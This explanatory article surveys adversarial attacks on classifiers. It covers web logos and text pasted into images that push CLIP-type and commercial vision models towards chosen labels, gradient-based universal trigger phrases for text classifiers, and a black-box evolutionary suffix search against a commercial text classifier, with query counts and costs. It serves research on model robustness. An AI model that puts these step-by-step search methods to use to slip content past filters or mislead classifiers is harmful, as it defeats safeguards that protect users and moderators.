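# Finding Text and Image Artifacts That Mislead Classifiers, and Estimating Their Effect from Few Samples

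## Artifacts, classifiers and the cost of testing every candidate

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "smiling" or "frowning". A text classifier does the same with a passage of writing, for instance by labelling a film review positive or negative. Adding a word, a logo or a small picture that has no bearing on the right answer can change the label, sometimes to one chosen beforehand. A spammer could use such additions to get material past a filter. For people who build classifiers, they are evidence that a model has learned something it should not have. Finding them mostly means trying a great many candidates.

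A model that sorts portraits into child, teen, adult and senior can label a photograph of a teenager correctly, then change its answer to "senior" when someone pastes a small retirement-themed graphic near the top edge, leaving the face untouched. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, collected cases of this kind by searching about 87,000 graphics from the web. For "senior", the most effective graphics included medical symbols and retirement imagery, and the most effective text included the word "Retirement" and the misspelling "senors".

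Such an addition is an *artifact*, a piece of text or a graphic that someone adds to an input without changing what the input is about. The *target class* is the label that this person wants the classifier to return, here "senior". Checking that an addition leaves the subject unchanged takes some care. *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, looked for logos that push a classifier towards "traffic light". A logo that depicts a traffic light would score highly in such a search, but a classifier that responds to it is hardly making a mistake. One author therefore checked the 50 top-scoring logos by hand and removed those that showed the target, which took under two minutes per task. The remaining logos included an organisation's red, green and blue emblem, which made a model mistake a parking meter for a traffic light.

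### How a CLIP-type model chooses a label

Much of the work on image artifacts concerns CLIP and the many models built on the same plan. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image's embedding is closer in direction to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions.

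To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short caption for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and runs the text encoder over these captions. For a new picture the image encoder produces an embedding $z$, and the score of class $k$ is

$$s_k = \rho \, (u_k \cdot z)$$

where $u_k$ is the embedding of the $k$-th caption and $\rho$ is a constant that the model learned in training. Both arrows have length one, so their product is the cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. A softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest one is the answer. The class embeddings do not depend on the picture. A program computes them once and stores them, after which a single run of the image encoder gives a score for every class, whether there are two or 211.

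This design lets a user add new classes without retraining the model. It also puts pictures and words into one space, which creates a weakness. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) explain in *Not What You Asked For* that visible text in a picture can activate text-like features in the image encoder, which then compete with the visual evidence for the final score. They cite a benchmark of 99 models in which misleading handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

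The training data largely explain why CLIP-type models respond to text in images. Many of these models learn from LAION-2B, a public collection of nearly two billion images. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-detection software over the collection and found visible text in about 55% of the images. For about 61% of those, the caption repeated at least one visible word exactly. A model can match such an image to its caption by recognising the letters, whatever else the image shows. To check whether OpenAI's CLIP relies on this, Lin and colleagues painted over the text, and the mean similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas that had held text in other images lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words rather than from the retouching.

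Logos seem to work in the same way, if less directly. A correlation is *spurious* when a feature accompanies a class in the training data without being part of what the class means. Logos are common on the web, and a model trained on retirement logos alongside text about older people may have learned to associate the two. This explanation fits other artifacts less well. *SLANT* includes an Adidas logo that led a model to label a person "greedy", and several logos that pushed content-moderation models towards "harmless" although the authors saw no clear connection with harmlessness. Nobody would have guessed these from the class names, which is the main reason to search by trial.

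Newer models have the weakness too. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked commercial models whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They then added a small Getty Images logo to the generated pictures that each model had identified correctly. With the logo, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified 58.92% of these pictures as real, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 classified 37.99% as real. Replacing the logo with two unrelated words changed only 4.28% and 6.08% of the verdicts, so covering part of the picture cannot account for the result. Both models already leaned towards "real", correctly identifying only 53.8% and 32.9% of the generated pictures without a logo. For CLIP, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, suppress the internal components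 that carry information about lettering. This improves classification under attack by up to 46.9% and reduces general accuracy by at most 1%.

### From faint noise to pasted pictures

The idea of one addition that works on many inputs is older than CLIP. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single fixed pattern of faint noise makes an image classifier mislabel most photographs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and the single word "nobody" made another model return "contradiction" for 99.43% of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implied the second. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* (2021) described how handwriting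 can mislead CLIP, and how adding a string of dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank. The best-known case, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, is an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod", which CLIP labelled an iPod. Researchers had also been designing copy/paste attacks by hand, inserting one natural image into another to change its label. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. They found hundreds of cases, including that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope tends to make a classifier return "carton".

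### Measuring an artifact

To measure an artifact, one adds it to inputs whose true class is something other than the target. These are *opposing-class inputs*. For "senior" they are portraits of children, teenagers and younger adults; portraits of seniors would tell us nothing, since the model ought to label them "senior" anyway. The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of tested inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class once the artifact is in place. For an artifact $a$, a target class $c^*$, a classifier $f$ and opposing-class inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

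$$\mathrm{ASR}(a, c^*) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x_i \oplus a) = c^* \right]$$

Here $\oplus$ means adding the artifact to the input, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If we add the retirement graphic to ten portraits and the model returns "senior" for seven, the ASR is 70%.

Perhaps one of those seven would have come out as "senior" without any graphic. The *effect* of an artifact is the change it causes, that is, the ASR minus the rate of target-class answers on the same inputs without the artifact. In this example it is 60 percentage points. Casper and colleagues report success with this subtraction, whereas Qraitem and colleagues rank their candidates by the plain share. (An artifact can also succeed by hiding something important in the picture, which calls for a correction of its own.)

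A *universal artifact* works on most inputs of a kind, so a high ASR over varied inputs identifies one. It takes only one search to find, whereas an artifact made for a single photograph requires a new search for the next photograph. A universal artifact is also more dangerous because anyone can reuse it without access to the model.

The *search set* consists of the inputs that a search uses to score or optimise its candidates. The *held-out set* consists of inputs that the search never uses, kept for measuring the artifacts it chooses. The two are kept separate because a search could pick an artifact that happens to suit the inputs it saw. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their noise patterns on 10,000 images and measured them on 50,000 others. For the network GoogLeNet, the pattern changed 80.8% of the labels in the search set and 78.9% in the held-out set, a small drop. Their search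 set had about ten images for each of 1,000 classes, the same number per class that Qraitem and colleagues use. In a two-class task, ten per class is only twenty images, so the GoogLeNet result is little evidence that the drop would also be small with a search set of that size.

A *query* is one run of the classifier on one input. How much a searcher learns from a query depends on their access to the classifier. According to *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), white-box access to a CLIP-type model covers the image encoder, class embeddings, scores, labels and gradients. A gradient shows whether a score would rise or fall, and how fast, if each part of the input were changed slightly. A searcher can use gradients to construct an artifact step by step, as Wallace and colleagues did with their trigger words.

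A searcher who can see only the classifier's answers submits an input and gets back a label. This is enough to test ready-made logos by pasting each one into pictures, submitting them and counting how often the classifier returns the target class. Because labels are enough, Qraitem and colleagues think people who know nothing about how neural networks work can carry out these attacks. But a failed query gives little hint about which candidate to try next.

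### What a full search costs

The set of artifacts among which a search chooses is its *candidate pool*. Testing the whole pool costs

queries = candidates × inputs × placements

where a placement is a position in the picture (or, for text, a place in the passage). Every combination of logo, photograph and position makes a new picture, so the image encoder has to run afresh each time. Only the class embeddings carry over. The table works the equation for 87,000 candidates and ten images per class, first with one placement per image and then with nine, a three-by-three grid chosen for illustration.

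| Task | Images | Queries, one placement | Queries, nine placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes (smiling, frowning) | 20 | 1.74 million | 15.7 million |
| Four classes (age groups) | 40 | 3.48 million | 31.3 million |
| 211 classes (countries) | 2,110 | 183.6 million | 1.65 billion |

On a private machine that processes, say, 1,000 pictures a second, the two-class search with one placement takes 29 minutes and the 211-class search about 51 hours. Through a remote service that processes one picture a second, the same searches take 20 days and nearly six years. Computing effects as well as success rates takes almost no extra time, because the model has to process each unaltered photograph only once, and all 87,000 candidates can share that result.

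The 184 million queries for 211 countries cover every country as a target. If the model returns "Japan" for a photograph from Brazil carrying a logo, the query counts as a success for that logo when the target is Japan and as a failure when the target is France or Kenya. One pass over images of all classes therefore scores an artifact for every target class, excluding each target's own images from its score. Running a separate search for each country, with 2,100 opposing-class images apiece, would take 38.5 billion queries and give the same information. Sharing queries between targets doesn't reduce the total in a two-class task, since each image opposes only one target. A search for "smiling" alone needs only the ten frowning faces, or 870,000 queries.

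Using ten images per class therefore produces tests of very different sizes. With two classes, each ASR is computed from ten images of the opposing class, so it can only change in steps of ten percentage points. The search with 211 classes uses 2,100 images for each ASR, probably far more than anyone needs to see that a logo has no effect. Using twenty photographs from twenty different countries would bring the larger search back down to 1.74 million queries, but the score would be less precise and would provide no evidence about the other 191 countries. Qraitem and colleagues instead reduce the number of placements they test. They put each candidate at random positions during the main search and compare positions only for the highest-scoring artifacts.

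## Searching web images for text and logos that mislead a classifier

Qraitem and colleagues searched graphics from Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a public collection of about 12 million captioned web images that Google researchers assembled in 2021. Companies usually publish a logo as a separate image file, so such collections contain many pictures that show only a logo. An attacker can paste these onto a photograph unedited. CLIP-type models were trained on similar web collections, which may well have included the same logos.

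### Building the pool of candidates

To pick out the graphics, Qraitem and colleagues used CLIP as a search engine. They wrote some general prompts, such as "a photo of a graphic", computed how similar each image in the collection was to them, and kept the top 1%. In *SLANT*, where Qraitem and colleagues had built a logo bank by the same method a year earlier, the ranking score of an image $x$ was

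$$S(x) = \sum_{p \in P} \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x, p)$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and CLIPScore is a rescaled cosine similarity. The top 1% came to about 87,000 images in both studies, which implies that the authors scanned about 8.7 million images rather than the full 12 million. (CC12M is a list of web links, and links stop working over the years.)

Scanning 8.7 million images takes 8.7 million runs of an image encoder, ten times the 870,000 queries needed to test the whole pool on ten frowning faces. But the searcher makes these runs on a private copy of CLIP, without querying the classifier under attack, and at 1,000 images a second they take about two and a half hours. The scan is needed only once because the prompts describe graphics in general, so the same pool can serve for "senior", "Japan" or any other target.

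The authors checked a random sample of 1,000 retrieved images and found that fewer than 2% were not graphics. (For *SLANT* they had checked 200 and also found 2%.) The pool may therefore contain up to about 1,700 images that are not graphics. Most of them will have no effect, but a few could rank near the top of a search. For example, a small portrait of an elderly man would rank high for "senior" because of his apparent age rather than any logo. The authors did not count the usable graphics that fell outside the top 1%, and the method misses logos that appear on shirts and shopfronts rather than as separate images.

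Text-detection software then reads each graphic and separates those with lettering from those without. The words it reads also become candidates. Qraitem and colleagues describe their text artifacts in their conference slides as text scraped from graphics, so a retirement home's logo can enter the search both as a picture and as plain words. This step may have produced some of the odd spellings among the results. "J^P^N", an effective text artifact for "Japan", is roughly what such software might return for a logo whose As have no crossbars.

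Older "typographic" attacks write the name of the class the attacker wants on the picture. To keep their search distinct from these, the authors removed any text that exactly matches a class name, but this filter misses near matches. "Senors", which pushes models towards "senior", is two letter changes away from the class name. *Supplementary for Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, by Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, also lists "BING" for "Boeing", which is two deletions away. Some of the text the authors call unrelated is therefore a close misspelling of the class name, and a filter that tolerated small spelling differences would catch it. It would still miss "Retirement" for "senior" and "K-POP" for "South Korea", which are linked to their classes only by association.

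### Ranking first, placement later

The program then measures the ASR of each candidate in the pool at random positions and keeps the few candidates of each type with the highest ASR. In the last stage, it tries each of these at every position in a fixed set and keeps the most successful one.

Trying every position for every candidate would cost $|A| \times |D| \times |L|$ queries, for $|A|$ candidates, $|D|$ images and $|L|$ positions. If $s$ candidates survive the ranking, the postponed version costs

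$$|A| \times |D| \; + \; s \times |D| \times |L|$$

Only the surviving candidates now need to be tested at every position. With ten frowning faces and nine positions, the exhaustive search takes 7.83 million queries. If 30 candidates survive, the postponed version takes 870,000 queries for the ranking and 2,700 for the positions, about a ninth as many in all. Finer placement, with 100 positions, would raise the last stage to only 30,000 queries, while the exhaustive search would need 87 million.

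The saving has a drawback, because a score from random positions averages over good and bad ones. For example, a logo that succeeds on 90% of pictures at the top centre and on 10% at each of the other eight positions would average 19%, and so rank below a logo that succeeds on 30% of pictures everywhere. Qraitem and colleagues count the preference for artifacts that work anywhere as an advantage. It helps an attacker who cannot control where the artifact ends up, but an attacker who can choose the position may miss the best candidate.

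This matters more if artifacts differ widely in their best positions. In this study all three types did best near the top middle, so the loss may be small. Given that finding, one could instead score every candidate at the top middle from the start, using the same amount of compute.

### Tests on faces, aircraft and countries

The authors tested the method on five tasks. Two use portraits from the FairFace dataset and involve classifying gender (two classes) and age (four classes). The other three are telling whether a celebrity is smiling, identifying an aircraft, and naming which of 211 countries a photograph comes from. The artifacts were fully opaque and a tenth of the size of the image. The authors measured the final success rates on a separate test set, leaving out pictures that the model got wrong when a blank patch covered the artifact's position.

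They ran the attack on OpenAI's CLIP and two other kinds of model, SigLIP and LLaVA. SigLIP was trained to judge each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, rather than by comparing captions. LLaVA feeds the output of a CLIP image encoder into a large language model, which answers in words. They also compared three encoder sizes and two training collections, the lightly filtered LAION and the more carefully filtered DataComp. These models date from 2021 to 2023, but the Getty Images result with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that logos still mislead much newer ones.

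Success rates reached about 90%. Text was the most effective type, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. The artifacts also raised the models' confidence in the target class, with the three types ranking in the same order. OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable model, while SigLIP and LLaVA were both moderately less vulnerable, to about the same degree. Training on DataComp helped only slightly. Its filters select for image quality and similarity to standard benchmarks but do not specifically remove logos or lettering. The largest encoder was more vulnerable to text than the smaller ones, which the authors attribute to its better reading ability.

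The table gives some of the artifacts that the search ranked highly.

| Target class | Text | Graphics with text | Graphics without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | "J^P^N" | Japan Cloud logo | Red-and-white designs resembling the flag |
| Boeing | "BING" | The Boring Company logo | Logos of the Portland Trail Blazers and Atlanta Hawks basketball teams |
| Airbus | "ABUS" | "Abacus" and "Arbys" logos | The Airbus logo, a Wi-Fi icon |

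The entries differ in how much they reveal about a model. A person might also take the Airbus logo on a plane as a sign that Airbus built it, so it is not absurd for a model to respond to it. A response to the basketball logos is harder to justify. The authors suggest that the logos' round and wing-like shapes may cause it.

According to the slides, text that the search found also misled the classifier more effectively than the class name itself. A typographic attack for the class "senior" uses only that word, while the search can choose the most effective of thousands of candidates, including near-copies of the word. Comparing artifact types requires similar caution, because the three pools may differ in size. The best few of a large pool tend to be stronger than the best few of a small one, even if the typical member is no different.

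Attacks on the portrait tasks succeeded more often than attacks on aircraft and countries. The authors' explanation is that text on the web often appears alongside people, whereas identifying an aircraft depends on fine visual detail. The number of classes may also matter. With two classes, any artifact that moves the model away from "frowning" produces "smiling". An artifact meant to produce "Japan" has to make the model choose it over 210 other countries, and one that merely confuses the model will usually produce some other wrong answer.

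The ranking of the artifact types can change with the task. Qraitem and colleagues also attacked image-to-text retrieval, in which a model picks the caption that best fits a photograph, on Flickr30K. Graphics with text succeeded in 83.4% of cases, graphics without text in 63.8% and text alone in 63.4%. Text alone, the strongest type in classification, had no advantage here over graphics without text. This may be because a pasted word can match a class name of one or two words more closely than it can match a full-sentence caption.

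### Two artifacts on one picture

Text and a graphic together had higher success rates than either alone, reaching nearly 100% in some cases. Qraitem and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of cue reinforce each other inside the model.

A high combined success rate is weak evidence that text and graphics reinforce each other. If a word succeeds on 80% of pictures and a logo on 60%, and their failures are unrelated, then at least one of them would succeed on $1 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 92\%$. A pair could come close to 100% without any interaction. Pictures on which both artifacts fail alone but succeed together would be better evidence, but such pictures probably exist even if the two effects only add. Suppose that "senior" trails "teen" by three points on some portrait, and that each artifact closes the gap by two. Neither changes the label alone, but the pair does. Only a gain larger than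 the sum of the separate effects would show reinforcement.

The number of possible pairs matters more to an attacker than the mechanism. A pool of 87,000 artifacts contains 3.78 billion pairs. Testing each pair on ten pictures would take 37.8 billion queries, or more than 14 months at 1,000 a second, and would cover only one of the 72 ways to place two different artifacts in nine positions. Searching all pairs is therefore impractical for most people. A simple shortcut is to combine only artifacts that did well alone. The 50 best words and the 50 best logos form 2,500 pairs, which take 25,000 queries to test on ten pictures. This shortcut misses artifacts that are weak separately but strong together, and nobody knows how common those are.

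### Comparing the winners with random logos

The earlier *SLANT* search was simpler. Qraitem and colleagues pasted every logo in the top left corner, ranked the logos by how often the model returned the target class, and kept the top 50. When positions are random, some of the difference between two logos' scores comes from where they were placed. A fixed corner avoids this without requiring more queries, although the ranking will favour logos that work well in that corner.

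Checking those 50 by hand, to remove logos that depict the target, took at most 2.4 seconds per logo. Checking the whole bank at that pace would take 58 hours, so it makes sense to rank the logos first. The check involves some judgement: Apple's logo came up repeatedly for the target "iPod" and was kept because it does not depict an iPod, even though Apple makes them.

The authors measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose "traffic light", "parachute", "iPod" and "starfish" as target classes and pasted one to four logos into the corners of each picture. CLIP's overall accuracy fell considerably as they added more logos. Its precision for the target class also fell, in some cases close to zero. For "traffic light", precision is the share of pictures given that label that really show a traffic light.

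That last figure, a precision near zero, is compatible with a low success rate. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures in each class. If logos caused the classifier to label just 5% of the other 49,950 pictures "traffic light", there would be about 2,500 false positives against at most 50 true ones, and precision would be at most about 2%. The loss of overall accuracy is a better guide to how many pictures changed their label.

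For faces, the authors asked models to choose between opposite adjectives, such as "greedy" and "generous". A photograph has no correct answer to this, so the relevant measure is how much a logo changes the rate at which a model chooses an adjective, rather than the rate itself. In one comparison, adding a single logo raised the rate of "greedy" by 40 percentage points. The rate of "cruel" rose by almost 60 points and approached 100%, so the model must have chosen "cruel" for roughly 40% of the faces without the logo. With more logos, the average rate of negative adjectives approached 100% for two versions of CLIP.

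As a control, the experiments were repeated with logos drawn at random from the bank, which had little effect on either ImageNet accuracy or the choice of adjectives. The logos found by the search are therefore far from typical, and their effect depends on their content, not just on covering a corner of the picture or adding a bright shape with sharp edges.

The control is less informative about how rare effective logos are. If one logo in a hundred worked well, the bank would contain 870 effective logos, but four drawn at random would include at least one of them only about 4% of the time. Estimating how many logos are effective would require scores for the whole bank, which the search computes anyway.

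The control also cannot distinguish a logo that draws the model towards "traffic light" from one that disrupts its predictions in general, because overall accuracy would fall in both cases. A stricter control would take logos that scored highly for "parachute" and count how often they produce "traffic light". If they rarely did, the link would be specific to the class. The cause would still be unclear, because a red, green and blue emblem might work through its colours alone, whatever captions it had in the training data. Scrambling the emblem while keeping its colours would help to test this.

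### Later work on the same idea

The study appeared at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025, and Qraitem and colleagues released their code on GitHub. The method works with any collection of captioned images, so others can run it on a different source of graphics or a newer model.

Later work may help explain why graphics without text can mislead classifiers. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) showed that models often report text in logos that contain only a symbol, even when the logo is flipped, rotated or blurred. A few directions in the embedding were responsible, and suppressing them hardly reduced accuracy. If a model treats a symbol as the brand's name, a pictorial logo may act partly as hidden text. The experiments used models that pass image features to a language model, as LLaVA does, so the finding may not apply to CLIP, which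 has no such step.

Most of the published artifacts have a connection with their class that is easy to see afterwards, though few people would have guessed it beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the artifacts as "seemingly irrelevant symbols or patterns", which fits only some of them, such as a basketball logo that makes a classifier predict "Boeing".

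An attacker can also start with one logo and alter it, instead of searching a bank for one that already works. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) keep a logo's outline and adjust its colours, size and position separately for each scene. They attack pairs of pictures, one in visible light and one in infrared, and count a success only if the model returns the target for both. On four datasets, the attack succeeded for 29% to 90% of pairs, while random patches never did.

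Their logos often depict the target, as when Ferrari's prancing horse is used to produce "horse", so the manual check in *SLANT* would have removed those logos. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random patches and three earlier patch attacks, but not with the unaltered logo, so it is hard to know how much the recolouring added. In one set of follow-up tests, fixing the logo's position and size reduced the success rate from 71% to 49%, a larger drop than fixing its colours caused.

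Altering a logo takes fewer queries than searching a bank of graphics if the attacker has only a few pictures. Zhang and colleagues try 20 versions of the logo in each of up to 200 rounds, and run each version once on the visible picture and once on the infrared picture, for up to 8,000 queries per pair. The 870,000 queries needed to test 87,000 graphics on ten faces would be enough for at least 108 such pairs. However, altering a logo this way requires the full list of class scores, while searching a bank requires only labels. An attacker with thousands of pictures would do better to search the bank once and reuse the result, provided that the chosen logo works on pictures outside the search set.

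## Building misleading words and phrases for text classifiers

Someone looking for misleading logos can collect logos from the web and test each one. Phrases are harder to list because every combination of words is a candidate. A vocabulary of 30,000 words gives 30,000 one-word candidates, 900 million two-word candidates and 27 trillion three-word candidates. At 1,000 queries a second, testing each candidate on ten inputs takes five minutes for single words, 104 days for two-word phrases and about 8,600 years for three-word phrases.

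A search can use far fewer queries because phrases can be changed one word at a time. If a phrase works a little, the searcher can swap one word, keep whichever phrase works better, and repeat. A bank of ready-made logos can't be searched this way. Text search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next word to try, which depends on how much of the model the searcher can see.

### Using the gradient to pick replacement words

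Wallace and colleagues assumed white-box access. A text classifier first converts each word into an embedding of perhaps 300 numbers and does the rest of its calculation on these embeddings. The *loss* is a number that falls as the model moves towards the target class. For a classifier it is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability. The search works as follows:

1. Start from a neutral phrase such as "the the the" and put it in front of a small batch of opposing-class inputs, for example positive film reviews if the target class is "negative".
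2. Run the model on the batch and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of each word in the phrase, averaged over the batch.
3. For each position in the phrase, use the gradient to estimate how the loss would change with every other word in the vocabulary, and keep the 20 or so most promising words.
4. Working from left to right, put each of these words into the phrase, run the model on the batch, and keep the word that gives the lowest loss.
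5. Repeat with new batches until the phrase stops improving.

The estimate in the third step is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope around the current word. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the word now in position $i$, $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement and $g_i$ the average gradient at that position, then

$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e_i) + (e' - e_i)^\top g_i$$

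The best replacement gives the lowest value on the right-hand side. Since $e_i$ is the same for every replacement, ranking the vocabulary only requires computing $e'^\top g_i$ for each word.

With 30,000 words and 300 numbers per word, this takes nine million multiplications per position, less work than a single run of any of the models that Wallace and colleagues attacked. One gradient computation covers all positions. With a batch of ten reviews, three positions and 20 candidate words per position, a full sweep through the phrase takes 610 runs, ten with gradients and 600 without. Testing the whole vocabulary in every position would take 900,000 runs, nearly 1,500 times as many.

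The search can also use a *beam search*, which keeps several good phrases at each step instead of one and extends them all. This guards against an early choice that looks good but doesn't lead to an effective phrase. With a beam of five, the fourth step takes about five times as much computation. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search improved results little or not at all for classifiers, but considerably for models that answer questions about a passage.

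### Where the estimate goes wrong

The slope is only reliable for small changes to an embedding, and replacing "the" with "fiennes" is a large one. The loss may curve well before the embedding reaches that of the new word. Each estimate also assumes that the rest of the phrase stays the same, so two words that each look promising may work badly together. Wallace and colleagues got much better results by running the model on several of the top-ranked words than by taking the first, which shows that the ranking is inexact.

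*ADAPT* (2026) tested the same kind of estimate in a search for text that activates chosen features inside a language model. Words with a better gradient rank lowered the loss more often, but the ranking favoured certain common tokens (words or pieces of words) more than chance would explain and ranked others too low even though they lowered the loss. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods with equal compute, mostly on getting language models to comply with harmful requests. A method that used random numbers in place of the gradient did about as well as a standard gradient method. So much of these searches' success probably comes from running the model on real candidates, and the gradient saves some of those runs.

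### The entailment result

The best-known result of Wallace and colleagues comes from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Adding one word to the front of the second sentence lowered accuracy on the entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. These figures match the three-model averages for "championship", and "nobody" lowered the average further, to 0.23%. The models date from 2016 to 2018, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

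A fall in accuracy does not show which label the model gave instead. Adding "championship" made one of the models label 98.40% of the entailment pairs "neutral" and only 1.54% "contradiction", so the word would be almost useless to someone targeting "contradiction". Adding "nobody" produced "contradiction" almost every time, compared with 1.96% of the time without it.

Random sampling can also find effective triggers without a gradient search. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested 256 random three-word strings, and the most damaging one lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.76% to 0.36%. Finding such an effective string in so small a sample suggests that there must be many others. Random sampling worked less well on film reviews, where the best string lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 49.17%, compared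 with 18.92% for a gradient search.

The attacks of Wallace and colleagues had much less effect on pairs whose sentences contradict each other, which lost 8 to 19 points on average. The researchers suspect the models predict entailment when the second sentence repeats many words from the first. A fixed word cannot create that overlap for every pair, so it is hard to find one that pushes contradictions towards entailment.

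### Words that change the right answer

Some words, like the logos that depict their target, make the target class a fair answer. For example, adding "awful" to the start of a review makes the review more negative. Wallace and colleagues therefore removed words on a sentiment list from the vocabulary. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack without this restriction and reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 8.6%, but their phrase, "sucks lifeless lifeless", is itself negative. Random search did almost as well, reducing accuracy to 11.3%, perhaps because the vocabulary contained so many negative words.

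Lists of banned words also have gaps. Song and colleagues also used one, but the gradient search still returned "drown soggy timeout", which most readers would take as a complaint. In fact-checking, according to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), the strongest words are often "not", "neither" and "nowhere", which change the claim so that the target class becomes the right answer. "Nobody" can do the same in SNLI. "Championship" is better evidence of a fault in the models because it doesn't negate anything.

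### Searching with only the model's answers

Outsiders can't get gradients from most commercial models. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) attacks one such model, Jev, which TypeSafe sells for making quick decisions about text. A developer writes a question, such as "Is this news text about sports?", and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer. The attacker can only add a suffix of up to 32 tokens to the text and read the probabilities.

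The method is an evolutionary search that keeps the 16 best suffixes so far and makes 64 new ones from them by substituting, inserting, deleting or moving words, or by combining two suffixes. It then queries Jev, keeps the best 16 of the old and new suffixes, and repeats. The words come from a list of about 110, and each task excludes words about its own subject, so a suffix for the sports question cannot contain "team" or "league". Excluding subject words keeps the right answer fixed more reliably than excluding sentiment words does. The totals exclude film reviews because added text can change a review's sentiment.

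They ran one search for each of nine document-classification datasets, which included news, patents, court decisions and research papers. They scored each candidate suffix by the average probability of the wrong answer across ten training documents, using one query per document. The limit of 5,000 applies to candidates rather than queries, so a search could take about 50,000 queries. The costs in the paper are consistent with this. The nine searches used between 2,003 and 5,000 candidates each, about 33,000 in all. At ten queries per candidate, that is about 330,000 queries, which cost $27. Separate searches on 180 single documents, with up to 2,000 queries each, cost $25.

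The nine suffixes changed the answer on 114 of 264 held-out documents, or 43% (95% interval 37–49%). Neither a neutral note of ordinary words nor direct commands to return the wrong label changed any answers. Since Jev got all of these documents right without a suffix, the success rate and the effect are the same. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with new queries and counted 122 changed answers, so random variation in Jev's answers explains little of the result.

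The interval treats the 264 documents as independent, but they share nine suffixes, whose success rates ranged from 10% to 67%. Nine searches are a small sample, and the success rate on a tenth dataset could easily fall outside 37–49%. The two weakest suffixes came from the two searches that tried all 5,000 candidates without raising the average probability of the wrong answer above one half. The other seven searches stopped soon after passing one half, then shortened the suffix as far as they could while keeping the average above that threshold. Their suffixes changed the classification of 53% of the held-out documents. A longer search with a stricter target might well have found stronger suffixes.

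Searching for a separate suffix for each document succeeded on 58 of 180 documents (32%), a lower rate than that of a suffix made for the whole dataset. The smaller query budget is a likely reason. Each separate search had at most 2,000 queries, about a twenty-fifth of the maximum for a shared suffix, and success was still rising when the queries ran out. For the same number of queries, though, a shared suffix is more effective.

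The search depends on seeing the classifier's probabilities. It started from a short text that changed none of the 264 answers, so a searcher who saw only labels would probably have scored many candidates in a row at zero out of ten. With probabilities, the searcher can see that a suffix is an improvement when it raises the chance of the wrong answer from 2% to 5%, before any label changes.

Word order matters too. Shuffling the words in the suffixes reduced their success on the held-out documents to zero. A search that tests words one at a time would miss such phrases, because the words have no effect unless they are in the right order.

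### The price of sounding natural

Phrases like "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to detect with a filter for rare words. Song and colleagues calculated that the words in this phrase appear 14 times on average in the classifier's training data, compared with about 6,700 times for the words of an ordinary review.

To find phrases that read more like English, one method searches the outputs of a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The search follows the gradient to adjust those numbers, and a limit on how far they can move from their starting values keeps the phrases readable. The search was run from 256 starting points, and the winning phrase had the best combined score for attack strength and fluency, with fluency measured by how predictable the phrase was to the language model GPT-2.

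The table compares this method with two others on film reviews. It gives the classifier's accuracy after the phrase is added, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Without a phrase, the classifier correctly classified 89.00% of positive and 82.57% of negative reviews.

| Reviews | Words in phrase | Best of 256 random strings | Natural phrases | Unrestricted gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
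| Positive | 3 | 49.17% | 43.01% | 18.92% |
| Positive | 5 | 47.19% | 25.85% | 10.67% |
| Positive | 8 | 41.58% | 26.95% | 15.51% |
| Negative | 3 | 32.79% | 19.96% | 9.10% |
| Negative | 5 | 23.90% | 17.11% | 5.26% |
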